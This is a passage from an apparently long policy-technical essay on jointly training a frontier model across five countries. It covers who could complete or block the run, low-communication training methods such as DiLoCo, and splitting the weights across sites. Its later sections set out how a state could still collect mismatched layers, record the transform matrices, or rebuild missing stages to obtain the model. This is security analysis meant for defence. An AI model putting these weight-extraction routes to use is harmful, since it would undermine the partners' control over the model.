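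If the largest host has less than half of the chips, there is a range of deadlines for which it can neither complete nor block the run alone. A host with 40% of the chips could block the run alone only if the deadline were under 167 days, and could complete it alone only if the deadline were 250 days or more. If five countries each had a fifth of the chips, the range would extend from 125 days to 500. MacAskill's plan would put half of the chips in the United States, which would leave no such range.

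Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly acquired chips during a run, so these shares could change. B would need about 111,000 chips, three times its share, to finish the whole run in 270 days. The remaining work also shrinks as training goes on. A could not do the whole run alone in 150 days, but it would finish on day 150 if it broke away on day 50 with a current copy of the model.

The power to block can also run out under a voting rule. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes in the original satellite organisation. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the European members could block these decisions as a group. But on matters such as budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement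 fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The United States could then go ahead with the support of those three countries, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions. A country that withdraws its site from a run may likewise only delay it, and whether this counts as blocking depends on the deadline.

### Chips, weights, synchroniser and data

To complete a run, a coalition needs chips, the complete weights or a checkpoint, a synchroniser and the training data. Each can be spread differently across the countries, so each has its own rule for which coalitions have enough of it.

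*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a system whose rules differ widely between weights, data and synchronisation. Every group of chips has its own replica of the model, so k is 1 for the weights. Each group trains on its own portion of the data, so a coalition lacks the portions of everyone outside it. It could collect public text again, but perhaps not another country's private records. The synchroniser proceeds once it has received updates from a minimum number of groups, but that minimum is a software setting, and a coalition running its own synchroniser could lower it.

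As with combined votes, a coalition can complete a run only if it satisfies all four rules, and it can block the run by defeating any one of them. The ingredient that is hardest to assemble therefore determines who can complete the run. If one country alone holds something the others cannot replace in time, it can stop the run however few chips it has.

Partners can offset a large host's advantage by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among all the countries. In the five-country run with a 200-day deadline, A has enough chips to finish in time alone. If recovering the key takes any three countries, completing the run requires either A and two others or all four of the others. Blocking it requires either A and one other or three of the others, so no country can complete or block the run alone. This is equivalent to a vote in which A has two votes, the others have one each, and four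 votes are needed to complete the run. It assumes that A cannot get at the weights without the key, which is doubtful while its chips are training on them.

Countries can have equal shares of the chips and still have very unequal power over the run. Suppose the five countries have 60,000 chips each and divide the layers among them. All of them have the code and the data, but they store full checkpoints only in country C. The deadline is again 200 days. If only chips mattered, any three countries could complete the run and any three could block it.

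If C withdraws, the other four lose its layers and have no checkpoint to restore them from. If they start again from random weights instead of trying to retrain the missing fifth of the model, they need 125 days with four fifths of the chips, so they meet the deadline only if C leaves by day 75. C can load the latest checkpoint onto its own chips and continue at a fifth of the original speed. If it leaves on day 75, the remaining 25 days of work take it 125 days, and it finishes on day 200.

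After day 75, C can finish the run alone, and the other four countries cannot finish it without C. Machover and Terrington call a player with both powers a dictator. C has no more chips than any other country, and it holds this position only because the partners keep their backups there. If they stored a second set of checkpoints in country D, C could no longer block the run alone, but D could then finish it alone as well.

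## How far apart the sites can be: training with little communication

The deadlines in the last section assumed that the five countries lose no time to slow links. With ordinary training methods and an ordinary long-distance connection, they would spend almost all their time waiting for data. To avoid this, they can either lay far faster cables or use training methods that send less data. Since 2023, researchers, many of them at Google, have shown that such methods work well on models of up to about ten billion weights, a hundredth the size of the model in the five-country example.

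### Why ordinary training keeps chips together

In data-parallel training, no replica can begin the next step until it has the average of all the replicas' gradients. In the five-country example, a gradient stored at 16-bit precision is 2 TB, or 16 terabits. If the chips take 5 seconds to compute a step, a site needs a link of 3.2 terabits per second (Tbit/s) to send its gradient in that time.

Five seconds is a plausible length for a training step. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or word fragment), so a trillion-weight model can process about 170 trillion tokens with 10^27 operations. A hundred days contain 1.7 million five-second steps, so each step would process roughly 96 million tokens. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 used up to 63 million per step, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*.

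A business internet connection might carry 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). At that speed, each gradient would take 27 minutes to send, and the 100-day run would last 88 years.

The delay from distance is a smaller problem. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so it crosses 10,000 km in 50 milliseconds, a hundredth of the step time. The delay would badly slow only tensor parallelism, which developers would therefore keep within each site under any of the methods below.

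### Faster cables

Epoch AI worked out what network distant sites would need to train a model in the ordinary way, exchanging gradients after every step. The plan connects 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern United States with 4,800 km of fibre. Together, the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and train a model of 72 trillion weights in about 100 days, using 5×10^28 operations. Each exchange could take at most a quarter of a second, or 5% of the step, so the run would last at most five days longer than it would on a single site.

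Neighbouring sites would need a link of 6,000 Tbit/s, thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. Epoch AI still estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion for the data centres. The servers would cost another $150 billion. Nvidia has tested a similar method with a 340-billion-parameter model and two data centres 1,000 km apart.

The five-country model is 72 times smaller. Under the same 5% rule, each site would need at least 64 Tbit/s, about a third of MAREA's capacity. Governments that can pay for 300,000 chips could probably afford this, although Epoch AI's prices are for fibre buried along American highways, not a new cable across an ocean. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can find the electricity, because a network adds engineering work and more parts that can fail.

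### DiLoCo

The alternative is to let each site train alone for a while. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method of this kind at Google DeepMind. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". One round goes as follows:

1. All sites start from the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its replica for H steps on its own text with an ordinary optimizer such as Adam. During this time only the chips within a site exchange gradients.
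3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The result is its outer gradient, which has one entry per weight, like an ordinary gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimizer, the outer one, uses the average to update θ, and all sites begin the next round from the result.

With M sites, and θₘ for the weights that site m has reached after its H steps, the formulas are

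Δₘ = θ − θₘ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

u ← μ·u + Δ

θ ← θ − η·(μ·u + Δ)

The last two lines are a Nesterov step. u is a running sum of past outer gradients, μ sets how slowly they fade, and η is the outer step size. If μ is 0 and η is 1, the step sets θ to the average of the sites' weights.

In a simple example, one weight starts at 1.00 on two sites. After H steps it is 0.90 on one and 0.94 on the other, so the outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06 and their average is 0.08. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. With μ = 0.9, η = 0.4 and u starting at zero, the Nesterov step lowers it by 0.061, to about 0.94. If the sites produce the same average of 0.08 in the next round, the step grows to 0.087. If they instead move the weight back up by an average of 0.08, it rises by only 0.035. The outer optimizer thus takes larger steps in a direction that persists from round to round.

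The averages that Adam keeps for each weight never leave their site. Δ is a difference between two sets of weights, so it is generally not the gradient of any function. The evidence that the method works therefore comes mainly from experiments.

In the main experiment, Douillard and colleagues took a 150-million-parameter model already trained for 24,000 steps and trained it for another 64,000 using eight replicas that exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation reached 15.30 and required 500 times as much communication. When the replicas exchanged updates every 1,000 steps, perplexity was only 2.9% higher than when they did so every 50 steps.

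The eight replicas also trained on different kinds of text, because the team had first sorted the data into clusters of similar documents. The final result was about as good as with a random division. This is somewhat encouraging for countries that would each contribute text in their own language, though the experiment divided a single English-language collection.

### Smaller pieces and fewer bits

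DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not the peak. If the five sites exchange updates every 100 steps but still have to send all 16 terabits within 5 seconds, they need the same 3.2 Tbit/s link as before and leave it idle 99% of the time. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) introduced three changes to solve this.

The sites can divide the model into fragments of a few layers each and send the fragments in turn. Each fragment still trains for H steps between exchanges, but staggering the exchanges evens out the traffic. The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. The merged fragment is therefore a few steps out of date when it arrives, and each site blends it with its own newer version. On a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. With 5-second steps, ten steps would take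 50 seconds, so the time a signal takes to cross an ocean would hardly matter.

In the third change, the sites compressed the outer gradient by rounding each entry to 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the size. They added up the received numbers at full precision.

To test all three together, the team trained a one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens with two replicas and an exchange every 100 steps. The loss was 2.45, the same as with ordinary training. The replicas exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. On an idealised 1 Gbit/s link the run would take just under 9 hours instead of 1,097.

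Rounding to fewer bits throws information away, and small updates suffer most. Many compression methods repair this with error feedback. The site keeps what it failed to send, e, and adds it to the next update:

sent = C(Δ + e)

e ← Δ + e − sent

where C is the compression. Suppose that a weight's update is 0.3 in every round and the compression rounds down to whole numbers. Without error feedback the site sends 0 for ever. With it, the leftovers build up to 1.2 by the fourth round, so the site sends 1 and keeps 0.2. After ten rounds it has sent 3 in total, which is exactly right. The same trick works for sparsification, in which a site sends only some entries of the update and leaves out the rest.

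Four bits seem to be close to the limit for compressing updates by simple rounding. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that compressing the updates of a two-billion-parameter model raised the loss by 0.09% with 4 bits, by 32% with 2 bits and by 83% with 1 bit. The Google team behind the paper thinks more advanced compression might do better.

### Independent learners

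Streaming DiLoCo still makes the sites wait for each other, so one slow site delays the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this constraint. Each learner, a group of chips with its own replica of the model, trains at its own speed, and a central synchroniser merges the fragments and takes the outer step without waiting for every learner. The experiments used 24 fragments and exchanged one per step, so each fragment was exchanged every 24 steps.

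The synchroniser does fairly simple arithmetic and runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, but it keeps the merged weights. A country that hosted the whole synchroniser would therefore have a complete and current copy of the model on its territory, even if it hosted none of the AI chips.

The merging rule would also affect how much each country contributes to the model. The synchroniser weights a learner's update by the number of tokens it has processed, multiplied by its tokens per step. If country A ran its half of the chips as one large learner, that learner would process four times as many tokens as the learner in each other country, both overall and per step. Its update would therefore count 16 times as much as each of theirs, and A would supply 80% of every merged update with only 50% of the chips. A could avoid this by dividing its site into four learners of 37,500 H100-equivalents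 each. The run would then have eight equal learners, four in A and one in each of the other countries, and A would supply 50% of each merged update.

With many learners, plain averaging also makes the updates too small. The team found that different learners' updates are almost at right angles to each other. The average of M updates of equal length, all at right angles, is shorter than each update by a factor of √M, so with eight learners it has about 35% of the original length. The team therefore averages the lengths and directions separately and multiplies the results. For a two-billion-parameter model with 16 learners, this raised the average score on image tasks from 28.2 to 33.6.

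### The links the five countries would need

The figures below are simplified calculations based on a model with a trillion weights and a 5-second training step. They cover only the data one replica sends, spread evenly over time.

| What each replica sends | Link needed | Sent in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit gradient, every step | 3,200 Gbit/s | 3.5 million TB |
| 16-bit update, every 100 steps | 32 Gbit/s | 35,000 TB |
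| 4-bit update, every 24 steps | 33 Gbit/s | 36,000 TB |
| 4-bit update, every 100 steps | 8 Gbit/s | 8,600 TB |
| 4-bit update, every 500 steps | 1.6 Gbit/s | 1,700 TB |

The setup in the fourth row sends 4 terabits every 500 seconds, or 8 Gbit/s. This is 1/400 of the bandwidth in the first row, because the sites exchange data a hundredth as often and use a quarter as many bits for each number.

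A real network would need more capacity, partly because the merged result has to travel back to each site. If the five sites passed the data round in a ring, each link would carry 1.6 times as much. If they used one central synchroniser instead, its connection would have to carry the traffic of all five sites, or 40 Gbit/s in each direction. Even so, the partners could rent capacity on existing cables instead of laying new ones, since MAREA could carry 25,000 streams of 8 Gbit/s.

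Google's simulations show savings of a similar size. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), a post on the company's research website, reports that a run across eight data centres would need 198 Gbit/s with ordinary training and 0.84 Gbit/s with the new method. The underlying paper gives these figures for a model with five billion weights and training steps of one second.

### Whether the models are as good

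*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested how DiLoCo's effect on model quality changes with model size. The team trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion weights with ordinary data parallelism and with one, two, four and eight DiLoCo replicas, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, except for some of the smallest, and tuned the settings for each method separately. The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary training.

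| Weights in the model | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

More replicas make the model worse, but the effect is smaller for larger models. The team fitted curves to these results and used them to choose the settings for models of 4 and 10 billion weights. DiLoCo with two replicas beat ordinary training at both sizes, as the curves had predicted.

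A 1.1% rise in loss matters because even small improvements take a lot of computation. Between the 1.3-billion and 2.4-billion-parameter models, ordinary training needed 3.4 times as much computation to lower the loss by 5.4%. At that rate, making up for 1.1% takes about a quarter more computation. Epoch AI interprets the same experiments less favourably in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). It estimates that a developer using eight replicas instead of one would need 1.5 times as much computation for the same result. Extrapolated to 10,000 replicas, that would become six times as much.

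If the five-country run, with its eight learners, needed 25 to 50% more computation, it would take 125 to 150 days instead of 100. Country A could train at its own site with ordinary methods, without the extra computation, in 200 days, so working with its partners would save it only 50 to 75 days instead of 100. All five countries together would miss a 120-day deadline that A and three others could meet if no extra computation were needed. The extra computation might be much smaller for a model with a trillion weights if it keeps shrinking as models grow, but that model would be a hundred times larger than the largest one Charles and colleagues trained.

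Google's later experiments are more encouraging. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that a nine-billion-parameter model trained with eight learners averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for ordinary training, and 55.3% on image benchmarks, compared with 56.2%. Sixteen learners did slightly worse than eight on a small model. After further training for specific tasks, the differences were larger but favored neither method consistently. A five-billion-parameter model scored lower than its ordinarily trained equivalent on a test of knowledge (18.6% compared with 21.4%) but higher on school mathematics (35.4% compared with 23.8%).

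The team also cites a less favourable result from 2025, when Acker and colleagues trained a model with their own variant of DiLoCo. By the end of pre-training, the model was already worse than one trained the ordinary way. Most of the evidence for DiLoCo comes from the company that invented it, which has had more practice tuning it.

Google has also used the system to train a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, with eight learners: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. According to Douillard, the learners communicated at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which existing connections between data centres can usually provide. The run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data centre, and more than 20 times as fast as ordinary training over the same links. The paper calls the second comparison "somewhat contrived",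 because nobody would attempt ordinary training over such a distance without reserving more bandwidth.

For this run the paper reports speed but no benchmark scores. Douillard's post gives average scores of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for ordinary training, but those come from separate experiments with Google's Gemma 4 models. Google has therefore shown in separate runs that the method is fast over long distances and that it produces good models. It is reasonable to expect both at once, since the learners do the same calculations wherever they are.

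### Runs over the public internet

The same savings help the volunteer projects that Kryś and colleagues distinguish from company runs. These projects have tested training across borders more than companies have, though on a much smaller scale.

INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's ten-billion-parameter model, used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and 8-bit updates. The contributors' machines alternated between about 38 minutes of training and 7 minutes of exchanging updates, so communication took up about 16% of the time. Epoch AI estimates that 4-bit numbers and sparsification would have allowed a model eight times as large on the same connections, and that overlapping communication with training would have allowed a further doubling. INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as a contemporary model trained with a similar amount of computation, which suggests that the method did not reduce its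 capability much.

Covenant-72B, from the company Covenant AI, is seven times larger. It uses SparseLoCo, which combines DiLoCo with coarse rounding and sparsification. In a 2026 paper, its developers call the contributors "trustless peers", meaning that they do not have to trust each other. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the network then training the model achieved 9×10^17 useful operations a second, the highest rate Epoch AI had found in any active network of this kind. The five-country run would take 35 years at that speed.

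Epoch AI put the largest completed internet runs at between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 operations. Its other study implies about 5×10^26 for Grok 4, the largest frontier run known at the time. At the end of 2025, the largest frontier run was thus at least about 800 times larger than the largest internet run. Covenant-72B probably did not change the gap much, since a model of its size needs about 4×10^23 operations per trillion tokens. The largest internet runs had been growing twentyfold a year and frontier runs fivefold. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

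Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies will train frontier-scale models over the internet, mainly because they can't assemble enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2×10^25 operations in 100 days. Governments that already own large data centres don't have this problem, so the shortage is weak evidence about what they could do together. Epoch AI considers training over the internet technically feasible at frontier scale, although it expects some loss of quality and notes that many of the techniques are untested at scale or in combination.

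### Reinforcement learning across sites

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pre-training, because most of the work is generating answers, and the sites that do this don't need to exchange gradients. They receive the current weights, generate answers and send them back as text, which is far smaller than gradients. The site that trains the model can use answers generated with weights that are two to five updates old, so the other sites can keep working while new weights are being sent.

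Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, in what Epoch AI described at the end of 2025 as the largest decentralised run of its kind. More than 800 machines helped train an existing model with 32 billion weights, and the machines that generated answers used four times as much computation as those that updated the weights. The company trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster.

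In the five-country example, country A could update the weights while the other four generated answers. Each new version of the weights would be 2 TB, which takes 33 minutes to send uncompressed over an 8 Gbit/s link. The other countries would never hold the optimizer state, but each would receive a model it could use immediately.

### What low communication does not save

None of these methods reduces the number of chips needed. The five countries still need 300,000 H100-equivalents, and possibly more to make up for the loss from having several replicas. DiLoCo also needs more memory, 66% more according to Douillard and colleagues, because each replica must also store the last merged weights and the outer optimizer's running sum. With Streaming DiLoCo, a site can keep most of this extra data in cheaper memory outside the AI chips.

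The published tests are also far smaller than a frontier run. One of the larger direct comparisons with ordinary training used a five-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens. It took about 3×10^22 operations, roughly 1/33,000 of the five-country run. Companies may have done much larger tests without publishing them. Google's run over four regions took place in one country under one owner. INTELLECT-1 was trained across borders, but it had only ten billion parameters. Neither run involved five governments that each controlled a site and had reasons to distrust each other.

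DiLoCo makes long distances manageable by giving every site a full copy of the model. Between exchanges, the copy in country B differs from the others by at most a few hundred training steps out of 1.7 million, so B always has a nearly up-to-date model. The partners could prevent this by dividing the layers among the sites, but the sites would then have to exchange intermediate results in every step, which would undo most of DiLoCo's reduction in communication.

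## Dividing the weights so that no site holds the whole model

DiLoCo gives every site a full copy of the model, so any host in the five-country example could keep 2 TB of nearly current weights. To prevent this, the partners have to put different parts of the model in different countries and keep them apart throughout training. Each country then never receives most of the weights, whereas with encryption it would store all of them in a form it cannot read.

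Some ways of dividing a model still expose all of its weights to every site. Developers of very large models often use fully sharded data parallelism, in which every chip stores a fraction of each layer and fetches the rest from other chips whenever it computes with that layer. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) gives this exchange as the main reason large-model training needs such fast links, now approaching 1 TB per second. The exchange would also send the whole model through every country in each training step. With pipeline parallelism, the layers stay where they are and only intermediate results travel.

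### One batch through five countries

Suppose that the model's layers are 16,384 wide, which means that between layers the model represents each token as a list of 16,384 numbers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, estimate that a layer of width d has about 12d² weights. That makes 3.2 billion weights per layer here, so a trillion-weight model has about 310 layers. If the layers follow the share of chips, A holds the first 155 and B, C, D and E hold about 39 each. One batch then takes this route:

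1. A turns the text into lists of numbers, runs its layers and sends the results, called activations, to B.
2. B runs its layers on what it receives and sends its own activations to C. C and D do the same in turn.
3. E runs the last layers, makes the predictions and calculates the loss.
4. E works backwards through its layers. It calculates a gradient for each of its weights, which it keeps, and a gradient for each number it received from D, which it sends back to D.
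5. D, C, B and A do the same in turn, and each country updates its own layers.

The weights, their gradients and the optimizer state never cross a border. Each country has enough chips to train many copies of its own layers in parallel, and it can average the copies over its domestic network. No synchroniser collects the whole model.

Distance matters more here than with DiLoCo. If neighbouring sites are 10,000 km apart, a signal takes 0.4 seconds to cross four borders and come back, which is 8% of a 5-second step. If every batch has to finish before the next one starts, the run takes at least 108 days instead of 100. The partners can avoid this delay by starting the next batch early, but some layers then use slightly outdated weights.

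### The traffic at each border

The run processes about 170 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 2×10⁷ a second. At 16 bits per number, the activations for one token take up 262,144 bits. Each border carries 5.2 Tbit/s of activations in one direction and the same amount of gradients in the other, about 650 times the 8 Gbit/s that a replica sends with DiLoCo. This traffic doesn't depend on the number of layers on either side. B has an eighth of the chips but needs twice as much link capacity as A because it has two neighbours.

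Governments could probably pay for this bandwidth, which is about a fortieth of the capacity of MAREA, the Atlantic cable, and much less than the 64 Tbit/s that ordinary training would need under Epoch AI's 5% rule. A pipeline needs less because it can send data throughout the step, whereas ordinary training has to exchange a whole gradient in a short burst at the end. The partners would still need large amounts of reserved fibre and have a strong reason to compress the activations.

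Compressing activations is harder than compressing DiLoCo's updates. If B receives slightly wrong activations, the error carries through to C and every later layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan et al., 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In its tests of hundredfold compression, none of three common methods trained a usable model: sending only the largest entries, low-rank approximation and rounding. Rounding cannot even compress that much, since a 16-bit number shrinks at most sixteenfold.

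Their own method, which they first published under the title *Protocol Models*, changes the model so that there is less to send. They work at Pluralis Research, which develops ways to train models over the internet. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum. Ramasinghe and colleagues allow all layers to write only into the same k directions out of d. Everything that the layers have added up to a border then also lies in those k directions, and the sender can describe it with k numbers:

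c = (X − F)·U

X = c·Uᵀ + F

X is the list of d numbers for one token, and U is a table of k directions, which every site stores. F is a fixed starting list that the receiver can look up if it knows the token and its position. The receiver recovers X exactly, so no errors build up, and the same method works for the gradients in the backward pass. With k = 40 and d = 4,096, the sites send about a hundredth as much data as they would if they sent X in full.

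This means every country in a run shared by governments has to receive the training text, since it needs the tokens to look up F. The restriction also applies to every layer before the last border, because the running sum contains all their outputs, so the partners would have to design almost the whole model around the cables between them.

### How far the tests have gone

In most of their experiments, Ramasinghe and colleagues trained an eight-layer model with about 2 billion weights for 12 hours. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the compressed model reached a perplexity of 23.01 over simulated links of 80 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Ordinary training over links of 100 Gbit/s reached 23.08, while uncompressed training over the slow links only got down to 602. The team also trained a smaller model with 640 million weights on 12 billion tokens, which is roughly optimal for its size,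 and the compressed version again did slightly better.

Their largest test trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 chips in North America, Europe and Asia. No two consecutive stages were in the same region, so every exchange between stages went over a long-distance link of 60 to 350 Mbit/s. With compression, the run was as fast as one with all the chips in a single region. The same distant chips were 13 times slower without it. A pipeline split among five countries would need only four links across borders, compared with the 31 long-distance links in this test.

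Pluralis has since trained a model of similar size on far more text. Avraham and colleagues describe Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that they trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, ending in June 2026. They divided the model into seven stages and trained it on their own machines and 330 from outside contributors, most of which had consumer graphics cards. The loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s, although national data centres with uniform chips should lose less. Network delays and the type of graphics card limited the speed, but bandwidth above the required minimum made no difference.

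Training Pluralis-8B took about 3×10²² operations, 1/32,000 as many as the five-country run. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one organisation, though others are working on the problem. *ResBM* (2026) proposes a different design for pipelines on slow links, and engineers are building this design into IOTA, a decentralised training framework.

The method should be easier to use with larger models. If the width doubles, each border carries twice as much data, but the layers of each stage need four times as much computation, so the sites have more time to send each number. Larger models may also need a smaller share of their directions. Pluralis used 40 out of 2,048 for a model with a billion weights and about 51 out of 5,120 for Pluralis-8B. Avraham and colleagues decline to derive a law from two models. The last row of the table shows what the five countries would need if 51 directions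 were still enough.

| Design | Link needed, each way | Sent in 100 days, each way | Full model at every site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 4-bit update every 100 steps | 8 Gbit/s | 8,600 TB | yes |
| Pipeline, uncompressed | 5,200 Gbit/s | 5.6 million TB | no |
| Pipeline, hundredfold compression | 52 Gbit/s | 56,000 TB | no |
| Pipeline, 51 directions | 16 Gbit/s | 17,000 TB | no |

The pipeline figures are for one border. Even the hundredfold compression would reduce the traffic to a level that rented capacity on existing cables could carry. It is unknown whether a trillion-weight model learns as well when its layers can write into only about 160 of 16,384 directions.

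### Pieces that do not fit together

Dividing the layers alone does not stop someone from collecting them one at a time. In an open network like Pluralis's, a contributor could train one stage, leave, rejoin under another name and receive a different stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the weights regularly so that stages collected at different times do not work together.

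Let V be the last weight matrix before a border and U the first one after it. The site before the border generates a random invertible matrix T, sends it across, and both sites work it into their weights:

V → V·T

U → T⁻¹·U

V·T·T⁻¹·U equals V·U, so the whole model behaves as before. Both sites then delete T, and they repeat the process at intervals with a new matrix each time.

Suppose V and U are single numbers, 6 and 0.5, which together multiply a signal by 3. A transform with T = 2 changes them to 12 and 0.25, and another with T = 5 changes them to 60 and 0.05, so their product is still 3. But a thief who copied V after the first transform and U after the second has 12 and 0.05, which multiply the signal by 0.6. To correct this, the thief needs to know the 5. In a real model, the missing number is a matrix, the product of all the transforms between the two thefts.

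Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms to two finished models, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion weights and Llama 3.2 with one billion. Perplexity changed by less than 0.01 with 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, rounding errors ruined the models unless each site kept a more exact copy of its weights on disk. Applying a transform every 30 seconds increased response time by 3%, traffic by 0.1% and chip memory use by 10%.

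They also trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI, on 1.9 billion tokens. Transforming the weights every 100 steps added 1.6% to the training time and left the final loss practically unchanged. The runs used the Muon optimizer. Adam would not have worked, because it averages the squares of past gradients. Squaring removes the signs, and without them a site cannot convert the averages to match the transformed weights. Pluralis-8B used a form of Adam, so Pluralis would have to change its optimizer to combine the two methods. All tests of the transforms ran on single machines that simulated a network.

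To test how useful mismatched pieces are, Long and colleagues assembled a Llama 3.2 model with a mismatch between every two layers. Its initial perplexity was above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to reach that level from scratch. For a stricter target of 17, retraining took about 80%.

### A state is not a small attacker

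The defence depends on assumptions that suit a crowd of volunteers. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest, that the attacker controls a small share of the machines, and that the network assigns machines to stages at random. To get a matching set, an attacker must hold every stage within three consecutive intervals. With ten stages and three copies of each, an attacker with 1% of the machines has about a 1 in 40 billion chance of doing this in any such period. The same formula gives an attacker with half of the machines a 98% chance.

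The five countries would assign stages permanently rather than at random, so A would hold the same 155 layers throughout and could never obtain B's by rejoining. The transforms would instead protect the partners against theft spread over time. If A's spies copied C's layers in March and D's in May, the two sets would not fit together. Layers copied at the same moment would still fit, so A and B could combine theirs if they broke away together, and A would have the complete model if its agents copied the other four sites on one day.

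A could also keep its record of the transforms, since it helps to make every matrix at the border with B and nobody can verify that it deletes them. With the full list, A can match its own layers to a copy of B's from any date. An attacker can also often solve for a missing matrix by recording the activations when the same text passes a border at two different times. Long and colleagues think this is impractical in their network, where an attacker does not choose the text. In the five-country run, however, A feeds the text into the model and could repeat a passage on purpose while an accomplice recorded the activations further along.

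The 60% figure is therefore not a reliable minimum for this case. It comes from a model with a mismatch at every layer, while a thief who had all five national pieces from different dates would face only four mismatches. The four missing matrices contain about a billion numbers, a thousandth of the model's weights, and the thief could train them while leaving the other weights fixed. Long and colleagues do not report how much training it takes to repair so few mismatches, but they mention that the best training settings in such cases were closer to those for adjusting a finished model than for training a new one.

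Even the need for extensive retraining may not deter a state. Long and colleagues consider a model safe from individual attackers and small coalitions if an attack takes more than a tenth of the compute used in the original training. Country A could do a tenth of the five-country run on its own chips in 20 days, and 60% of the run in 120 days.

### What half a model is worth

Suppose A breaks away at the end of the run with only its own 155 finished layers. It cannot use them as they are, because only B's layers can process the activations they produce. But it could keep them fixed and train new layers on top. Long and colleagues mention this kind of attack but do not measure the resources it would take.

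Part of the saving comes from skipping gradient calculations for the fixed layers. Training takes six operations per weight and token: two for the forward pass, two for the gradients that travel back through the layers, and two for the gradients of the weights themselves. Fixed layers do not need the last two. If they come first in the model, no gradient has to travel back through them either, which saves two more. The table shows how long a country would take to rebuild the model on its own chips. Training from scratch would take A 200 days and B 800.

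| Layers the country already has | Operations per token, compared with scratch | Days if it needs all the tokens | Days if half are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first half of the model | 67% | 133 | 67 |
| A, last half of the model | 83% | 167 | 83 |
| B, an eighth from the middle | 96% | 767 | 383 |

So the partners would do better to put their largest host at the end of the pipeline than at the start. B's layers save B very little unless they also greatly reduce the number of tokens B needs.

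The main uncertainty is how many tokens A would need. A's layers have already learned to extract useful information from text, so the new layers should learn faster than they would on top of random weights, but they still make up half of the model. Developers sometimes shrink a finished model by removing some layers and retraining the rest. Their task is easier because they can test which layers matter least and train the smaller model to imitate the full one. A can't choose which layers are missing, and it can train its model to imitate the full model only if it still has access to that model.

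A might also settle for a smaller model, adding 39 new layers on top of its 155 for a total of about 625 billion weights. Training the new layers on all 170 trillion tokens would take only 58 days, because the fixed layers need only a forward pass. The result would probably be weaker than the full model, but A might prefer it to waiting 200 days. Half of the layers may therefore be valuable to a state that also has half of the chips, but of almost no use to one that has no chips to continue training.

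Neighbours could also reconstruct a missing piece by imitation. A sends B its inputs and C receives B's outputs, so A and C could pool their records and train substitute layers to turn the same inputs into the same outputs. In Avraham and colleagues' system, a single party could do this for every stage, because each stage returns its activations to a coordinating program, the trainer, rather than passing them directly to the next stage. The trainer holds no weights, but whoever runs all the trainers can record every stage's inputs and outputs.

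### Checkpoints, test copies and the finished model

A run can divide its weights during training and still leave complete copies elsewhere. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights of a model trained with their system. That may be true of the contributors to Pluralis-8B, but Pluralis had its own machines in every stage and was the only operator of the first and last, so its machines together held the whole model. They also regularly saved checkpoints of the stages to cloud storage, from which new contributors downloaded their starting weights. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised and depended on these machines.

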